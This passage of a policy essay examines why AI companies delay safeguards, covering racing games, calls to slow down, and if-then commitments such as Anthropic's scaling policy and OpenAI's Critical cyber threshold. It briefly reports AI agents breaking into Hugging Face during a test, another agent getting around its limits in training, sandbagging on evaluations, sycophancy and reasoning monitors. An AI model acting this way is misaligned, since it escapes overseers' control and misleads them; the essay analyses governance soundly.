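The State of AI argues that these warnings deserve more weight than an essay or interview, because managers are legally liable for what they tell investors. That liability is a good reason to think companies did not invent the risks for publicity. But listing too many risks is legally safer than leaving one out, so readers can't tell from the list how likely managers think a catastrophe is. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a great many risks.

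Shareholders may account for less of the pressure to put off safeguards than one would expect. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company's founders together hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which pledges to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. The founders could accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and other shareholders could not outvote them. But they still need to raise money and pay for computers. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the public benefit structure gives the company wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit is costly.

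An investor who owns shares in every AI company would prefer both companies in the game to invest, because their combined earnings are 6 when both invest, 4 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. Many people hold such shares through index funds and pensions. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run.

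### Companies that ask to be slowed down

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), almost 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

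The signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Each signatory could now see that senior people at rival companies shared the worry, the kind of knowledge Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm provides.

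Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped write the letter and that pacing AI was probably in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), one complaint from the letter's critics was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself.

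In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September, Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to taking only the first on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. The other two steps are an agreement on limits among companies in democratic countries and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that if developers coordinated their pace, they would have time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

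Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasonable defence of waiting resembles Bostrom's argument that a later pause can be worth more. But by the time models are capable enough for researchers to learn much from them, the companies also have far more revenue to lose.

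Altman agreed with the essay and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His answer suggests that each company can judge for itself when to wait. That would work if a company's own reasons for caution were strong enough, but the externality makes that doubtful.

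### Which game are they in?

When employees write that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they might be describing either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, a company that invests in safeguards while its rival skips them gets 0. But a company that knew its rival would invest would skip the safeguards in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt it would invest too.

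Some evidence fits a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a market-leading AI company as saying it expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Altman promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, though he could have let Anthropic bear the inconvenience alone. Companies also have some reason to fear an accident of their own. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

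All this is weaker than it looks, because people in a prisoner's dilemma also have a reason to promise cooperation. Anthropic's investors also learned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careful company could therefore suffer for a careless rival's mistake, which makes it even less attractive to be the only one investing in safeguards.

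Whether a company will adopt a safeguard if it expects its rivals to do the same probably depends on the safeguard. Giving evaluators access or delaying a model by six weeks does a leading company fairly little harm compared with a serious accident, so it may be willing to do either if it expects others to follow. But a company that stopped for a year could lose its lead even to freely downloadable models, which Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates are only about four months behind the best closed ones. It might well prefer to continue even if its rivals stopped, and then only a penalty would change that.

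Amodei thinks competition can also favour safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". In the second part of his essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If skilled people refuse to work for a careless company, the payoff for skipping a safeguard alone falls below 4. His only evidence is his own experience, and the method works best for practices that recruits can see and care about. He also admits that the method works better for the leading company, and that a safety-minded company speeds up the whole field by taking the lead.

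The two companies in the table are equals, but a company that is behind may have more to gain by skipping safeguards. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models a race between players who differ in capability. The outcome also depends on the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. In the last case, the laggard stops only when it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips does not help. The columnist applies this to America and China. Among American companies the pattern is unclear, since Musk and Zuckerberg both lead companies that are behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Musk endorsed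 the essay.

Even companies that wanted to invest in safeguards together would need a way to check on each other. Amodei used Cold War nuclear arms treaties as a model for limits on self-improving AI. The columnist objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. This is a good argument for on-site inspections.

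The companies would also need legal permission. American antitrust law forbids competitors to conspire in restraint of trade, and an agreement to halt development of certain models could look like a cartel restricting supply. Lawfare calls such an agreement a hard case, because courts condemn some agreements outright and weigh the benefits of others against their harm to competition. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers four schemes in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, accept the findings of a shared auditor, or obey a law. Public pressure or a law can penalise companies that skip a pause, while an auditor gives each company grounds to trust the others.

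### Sincere requests and favourable rules

President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Large AI companies could gain from licences and audits that smaller competitors can't afford, and the leading company could gain from any limit that keeps others from catching up.

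Karpf's Tech Policy Press essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive asked for a slower race. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik likewise thinks the rules the big companies prefer amount to self-regulation. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* saw the request as a plan to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

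In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gets 1 when both skip safeguards and 3 when both invest in them, so even a purely selfish company would welcome a penalty for skipping that applied to both, as long as it expected its rival to obey. This answers Trump's question, but it also means that a sincere request for regulation can look the same as a self-interested one. It is more useful to look at what the rule does than at why a company wants it. A fee that a large company can easily pay but a start-up can't would be suspicious. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would mainly restrict the companies asking for it.

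Amodei's proposals give mixed results on that test. Some of the five principles he set out in November, such as risk assessments and embedded evaluators, describe things Anthropic already does, so they would burden it less than its rivals. But he also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to achieve such self-improvement, and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If Zvi is right, Amodei is asking for a limit on what his company most depends on. Anthropic would not necessarily lose its position, because the limit would bind everyone, but his request is hard to explain as marketing.

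Zvi also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its development alone. Five weeks later, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model. A short delay doesn't refute his general point, but a company that only wanted to restrict its competitors would have had little reason to delay at all.

### How a warning comes to seem normal

Besides competition, organisations can put off safeguards because they get used to a risk that has not yet caused serious harm. NASA competed with Europe's Arianespace to launch commercial satellites, but it was a government agency funded mainly by Congress. In 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger despite warnings from engineers, a decision the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that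 hot gas would never damage the rings. In 1981, engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight. They investigated, judged it too slight to matter and kept flying. When later flights also damaged the rings, they accepted more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules, but their idea of acceptable risk had shifted in small steps that each seemed reasonable at the time.

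The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA on a conference call to wait for warmer weather. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its managers challenged the advice. The engineers understood the danger best but had no power to stop the launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled them and approved it. A booster joint failed the next day, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call.

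OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a much less serious case of the same weakness, involving a ChatGPT update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because automated tests and user trials looked good. The new version flattered people and encouraged them in harmful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. A year earlier, The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) had reported that the company squeezed safety tests of an earlier model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

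Anthropic once changed a requirement it had not met. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without doing everything it had promised. It had defined the dangerous abilities that would require the fourth level, but not the detailed tests meant to give early warning of them. The company answered that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original policy. The revision may have been sensible, and Anthropic did add safeguards to the model. But people judge each revision against the one before it, and standards slipped at NASA in the same way.

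Customer complaints can also lead companies to weaken safeguards. Anthropic was trying to relax some of the protections on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained that the models refused too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some of those refusals were probably mistakes, and removing them would improve the product without making it more dangerous. But customers don't see the attacks that refusals prevent, so a company that relies on their complaints will tend to relax its protections too much. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told The Wall Street Journal that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, as The State of AI recounts.

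Frequent incidents may make each new one seem ordinary. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's count of 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, though wider use and better reporting may explain part of the rise. Amodei seemed to have the danger of growing used to incidents in mind when he urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. There is also evidence that his own company, Anthropic, has not grown used to them. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

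### When companies held back

Companies have sometimes given up a commercial advantage for safety before anything went wrong. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the early market. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems was smaller. Anthropic acted early and alone, but its restraint ended as its rivals caught up, as one would expect in either game.

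In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, which it had not yet released, could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that people had missed for almost two decades. In August it said it did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, "Model 2", but it was not slowing development broadly. Meta delayed Muse, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the summer's incidents.

Except in OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's recent six-week delay, these companies held back a product while development continued. Musk thought this kind of restraint was realistic. It protects the public from misuse, and a company gives up less than it might seem to, since it can still use the model to write code and build the next one. But it does little about dangers that arise before release. For example, a rule about releases would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face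 during a test.

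## Triggers and if-then commitments

A company or government can decide how to respond to a danger before the danger is clear. It can do this by making an if-then commitment, a promise to take a particular action if an observable condition, called a trigger, occurs.

Deciding early shortens the response lag because by the time a crisis comes, people have already argued over what to do. During a crisis, every measure has identifiable losers, who can always ask for more evidence first. If they have already accepted the measure, everyone only has to agree that the trigger condition has occurred. Somebody still has to notice the danger and carry out the measure, so a trigger helps most where the delay comes from doubt, competing priorities or indecision.

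### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts. For a dam, they might be:

- an indicator, or what people measure, such as the water seeping through the wall each minute
- a threshold, or the reading that calls for action, say 50 litres a minute
- an action, such as lowering the reservoir by three metres
- an owner, the person who has to order the action, such as the engineer on duty
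- a cost for not acting, such as losing the licence to run the dam.

Without a threshold, the engineer has to decide during a storm how much seepage is too much. If nobody has been made responsible for giving the order, several people may each wait for another to do it. The penalty for not acting is the hardest part to set when people make promises about their own conduct. A company that monitors its own indicator and can rewrite its own rule may lose only some of its reputation if it does nothing.

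### Cash before the flood

The best evidence on triggers from outside AI comes from humanitarian aid. Agencies usually raise money after a disaster has shown what people need. When severe floods hit Bangladesh in 2019, cash from the United Nations' emergency fund reached households 100 days after the water peaked. For the next flood, the agencies agreed beforehand who would receive money, how much, and which forecast would trigger its release. The fund also committed the money in advance. The Center for Global Development points out that this removes the delay of raising money after the need has been proven.

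*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger with two stages, both tied to one measuring station on the Jamuna River. The first stage required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the river would exceed a flow expected about once in five years. Forecasts met this condition on 4 July 2020, and the World Food Programme began phoning households to check their details. The second stage required a forecast, five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. That forecast came on 11 July and committed the agency to pay.

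More than half of the 23,434 households received their money on 14 July, three days later, and most of the others received it by 18 July. On average, the cash arrived seven days before the water peaked in the recipients' area. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* calls this the fastest transfer in the fund's history. Each household got 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks of food.

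The emergency left no time for a randomised trial, but the agency's haste created a comparison group by accident. The agency paid through only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile payment services, bKash, so households on the same lists without a working bKash account got nothing. Ten to twelve weeks later, Pople and colleagues had interviewers phone 6,803 households that the agency had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had not. In a smaller survey five months after the flood, people recalled whether they had gone hungry during it. The right-hand column of the table shows the comparison group's result plus the estimated effect of the cash.

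| Outcome | Without the cash | With the cash |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey, after three months | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction from 0 to 10, after three months | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Most of these effects are modest, and not all of them lasted. After five months, the children in both groups ate about equally well and life satisfaction was the same, although adults who had received the cash were eating better.

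The two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, since recipients had slightly more schooling and nobody surveyed either group before the flood. The largest effect, on hunger, relies on what people remembered months later. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found a reduction of 36 percent rather than 62. The researchers also could not tell whether people prepared because they had money or because its arrival warned them of the flood, and they had no comparison group that received cash just after the flood. So the study is better evidence that a trigger speeds up payments than it is of how much the extra speed helps.

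The agencies had two advantages that people who write triggers for AI lack. Bangladesh has spent decades improving its river forecasts, which are now very accurate. The forecasts also came from flood forecasting centres rather than from the agencies that were obliged to act on them.

### If-then commitments for AI

Karnofsky (2024) described an if-then commitment for AI as a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if necessary. For example, a company might promise stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

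Holden Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he argued that their main political attraction was that people could support them without agreeing on whether major risks were imminent. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a weapon can accept a rule that applies only if it does. At the time, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce one.

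According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, Anthropic was the first company to adopt a framework of if-then commitments, in September 2023, and 11 others have since followed. These frameworks also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But sceptics can make such commitments without giving anything up, so the commitments are little evidence of how those sceptics will act when the condition is close to being met. Two companies had to decide how to act in that situation in 2026.

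### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into levels and tied each level to the capabilities that would require it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models improved faster than the company could protect them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge, though the company kept its existing safeguards.

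The main reason in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is competition, because if a careful company stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

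The last reason was that some of the safeguards for more capable models looked impossible for one company to achieve, such as security that could stop the best-equipped state hackers from stealing a model. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to achieve that level of security in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

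As Williams and Freund explain, this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. If the required action is ruinous, the people who read the indicator will want a lower number. This is a good reason not to give a company sole charge of a trigger when the required action is very expensive, but a weaker reason to drop the trigger, because an outside body could read the indicator instead.

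The old policy had worked where the required action was feasible. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would help novices make weapons, so it switched on the third level of safeguards without waiting for proof. Karnofsky believes the policy made the company's models much harder to trick into giving such help, because it forced many departments with other priorities to cooperate.

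Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model that could greatly speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither seems likely to arise often, because the leading companies are close together in capability and a single careless competitor would rule out the second. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it costs no more, but does not promise to delay anything while it does so.

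Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund are less harsh. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions, although Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firm. They think dropping the pledge made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, and they doubt that a published report admitting high risk would have the same effect.

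In the end they preferred the new version because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes an overall risk assessment every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund value both, but note that the company still largely evaluates itself.

Anthropic still chose to delay its next model that November, even though the pledge was gone and no trigger required it. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and rivals cannot rely on Anthropic to delay again.

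### OpenAI reaches its "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before its release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

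On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this and its first measures the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent.

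OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to reach that level. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for a release. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later.

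OpenAI supported its judgement by comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model. OpenAI also built a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, much as its agents had done to Hugging Face. With its usual safeguards off, the earlier model tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but models increasingly recognise tests, and more than 8 percent of the forbidden requests still got through this first layer of defence.

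Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads it. It did not halt all development of Astra, since smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, but at that point it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it concluded that Astra was Critical, it considered the safeguards sufficient, so it never publicly held both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were not ready. A company that controls both judgements can always make them at the same time. Still, OpenAI acted on the possibility 25 days before the formal finding, which gave more protection than waiting for certainty would have.

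OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the precautions brought great expense and delay to research. It estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. This small if-then rule is more precise than the large one because it specifies who has to act and how quickly.

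It's difficult to say how much of this restraint the framework caused. OpenAI had already begun to restrict its agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and it attributes the slower pace of training to both events. The break-in alone might have been enough. The September incident, in which another agent got around its limits during training, suggests that the new controls were weaker than the company had believed.

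*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, makes a stricter criticism that applies to every large developer. It asks what triggers people would have written in 2020. A plausible commitment was that companies should pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post concludes that companies should honour the promise they would have made. People in 2020 might have been wrong about what such behaviour would mean in practice, so it doesn't follow that companies should pause now. But the exercise helps counter the habit, seen at NASA, of tolerating each new warning sign because the last one did no harm.

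### Most alarms may be false

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Tests for dangerous models have the same problem. When few models are dangerous, even a good test can flag more safe models than dangerous ones.

If 5 percent of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones.

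| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged models, 45 (about 32 percent) are dangerous. If every flag leads to a pause, developers will pause about three times for each dangerous model they stop. Assuming a pause prevents all the harm a dangerous model would do, pausing is worthwhile only if that harm is more than about 3.1 times the harm caused by a pause.

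A second test can reduce the number of unnecessary pauses. If developers retest the 140 flagged models, and the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, it will flag about 40.5 of the dangerous models and 9.5 of the safe ones. About 81 percent of the models flagged twice will be dangerous. But developers who pause only after two flags will miss about 9.5 dangerous models, compared with 5 if they use the first test alone.

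Suppose a pause costs 10 units and a second test costs 1. Pausing at the first flag costs 1,400. Testing again and pausing only at a second flag costs 640, but lets through 4.5 additional dangerous models. The 760 saved is worthwhile only if each of those models would do less than about 169 units of harm, or 17 times the cost of a pause. For ordinary harms, a developer should therefore usually test again before pausing. For a catastrophe whose harm could be thousands of times the cost of a pause, it should pause at the first flag and accept that about two in three pauses will be unnecessary.

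Companies and governments may not tolerate many false alarms, and each one makes the next alarm less credible. Karnofsky expects that a company which stopped alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

The Bangladeshi scheme suggests two ways to reduce the harm from false alarms. One is to start with a small step. The first forecast only triggered phone calls, and the agency committed the money a week later, when the second forecast confirmed the danger. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened security immediately and kept testing Astra. The other is to choose an action that does some good even if the alarm is false. If the flood had never come, poor families would still have had money for food. Better protection against theft is also useful if a model turns out to be safe, whereas delaying a safe model for months is mostly a waste.

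Flags also become more likely to be correct as dangerous models become more common. If 20 percent of models were dangerous, 69 percent of the models flagged by the same test would be dangerous. A developer that treated most flags as false alarms one year could be making a serious mistake if it still did so a few years later.

The calculation assumes that someone knows how often the test is wrong, but nobody knows this for AI. River forecasters can compare their predictions with the river every year, while AI developers can't measure how many catastrophic models a test has caught because there have been no confirmed cases. Developers therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted because they could not rule out a danger. This rule produces more false alarms than acting only on proof, but it also works when the tests are inconclusive.

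### Moving thresholds and tests that run out

People can rewrite a threshold as they approach it. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's early ability to copy itself and adapt would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated members of its own staff. In February 2026, it removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher and kept only one for models that roughly double the pace of AI progress. By the end of May 2026, it had issued three more versions of its safety policy.

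Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it thought novices were more likely to misuse a model by tricking it than by persuading an employee to steal it. But if the people who write thresholds make honest mistakes, they should find some thresholds too lax and others too strict. Anthropic did tighten its policy in places. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI research, and in 2025 it added one for weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states. But these concerned more distant capabilities, while several of the changes that loosened the policy affected requirements the company would soon have had to meet. This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a reason to let someone else approve the changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the company's board approves them.

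A test can also become unreliable before a model reaches the threshold. METR estimates how long a task an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If a government had promised to act once models could do 40-hour tasks, these measurements could not have reliably shown whether models had reached that threshold.

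OpenAI had the same problem with Astra, which scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Once a model gets every question right, the test can't show how much better the next model is. OpenAI said it also suspected that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. River gauges avoid both problems, because a gauge can be tall enough for any plausible flood and past measurements don't affect how high the river rises.

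A well-written trigger should therefore state what happens if the indicator fails. The safest rule is to treat the threshold as crossed once the test can no longer show that it hasn't been. OpenAI has a version of this rule for models that deliberately do badly on tests. If it can't find a way around the problem, it is to assume the highest score the model might have achieved without deliberately underperforming. This rule also gives a developer that wants to avoid the triggered action a reason to fund better tests.

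### Triggers written into law

A law can bind competitors equally, punish a company that does not act, and put someone outside the company in charge of the indicator. Company promises mostly lack these features. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should probably decide which developers must prove their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. The company says it also aims to publish a "regulatory ladder", a set of rules that become stricter as the risk rises.

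Some researchers want triggers in international law. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) calls on the most powerful countries to agree in advance on what to do when AI comes too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and other countries would set the threshold. Signatories would have reason to check on one another and to make sure that nobody built uncontrollable AI elsewhere. The proposal builds on an article in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended if-then commitments.

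One reader objected that this leaves out the crucial detail of when to act, which the institutes would still have to work out. The objection is fair, because countries would be promising a drastic step without knowing what would trigger it. But a treaty with a fixed number could be worse, because the number could become a poor guide to danger, as the computing threshold in the 2023 US executive order did. A better treaty would fix the action and the burden of proof and let the institutes update the tests. The institutes would need protection from their own governments, which might want a high threshold while their country was ahead.

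The SAFE AI Act would instead leave officials to decide, when the time came, whether to slow or halt a company. That discretion lets them respond to dangers nobody foresaw and disregard a flawed test, but it also lets them hesitate or give in to a president who wants no delay. An automatic trigger would be most useful for the first, less disruptive steps, such as tighter security and an outside inspection, because a false alarm would do little damage. Officials could still decide whether to stop a model, but they would have to explain publicly if they chose not to.

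Legislators can also move their own deadlines and thresholds. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, partly because technical standards were late. That change was public and needed the agreement of many governments, whereas a company can revise its policy with a board vote. A legal trigger is therefore harder to move than a company's promise, but legislators may still move it if the people who have to comply aren't ready in time.

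## Capacity that exists before the crisis

A trigger only helps if somebody can take the action it calls for. An engineer who has to lower a reservoir when a gauge reaches a certain reading needs a sluice gate that opens, permission to open it and people who know how. Standing capacity means the staff, money, legal powers, plans and reporting channels that exist before a crisis. A government without it can be unready for a disaster that it foresaw in detail and even rehearsed.

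### Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

In July 2004, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than 300 people met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) describes a slow Category 3 hurricane that sent water over the city's levees and destroyed at least 500,000 buildings. The estimated death toll ranged from 25,000 to 100,000.

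Louisiana had begun asking for federal help with such a plan in 1999. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise five years later, but then cut the budget. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said the states had wanted to rehearse an evacuation from a storm that broke the levees. After the cut, they simulated a weaker storm and left the evacuation out. The organisers also put off a follow-up session until July 2005, so nobody had written any further plans when Katrina arrived in August. SourceWatch's *"Hurricane Pam" simulation* reports that FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said there had been no money for the follow-up.

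When Katrina broke the levees, tens of thousands of people were still in the city. More than 1,300 people died across the region. State and local officials argued that some ideas from the exercise had limited the damage. They may be right, but the missing part was the one that people without cars needed most.

In October 2016, Britain rehearsed a severe flu pandemic for three days in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the demands of such a pandemic, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*, a news report on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It produced four main areas of learning and 22 further lessons. East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) quotes one warning that proved important in 2020. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care,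 already under pressure, could cope.

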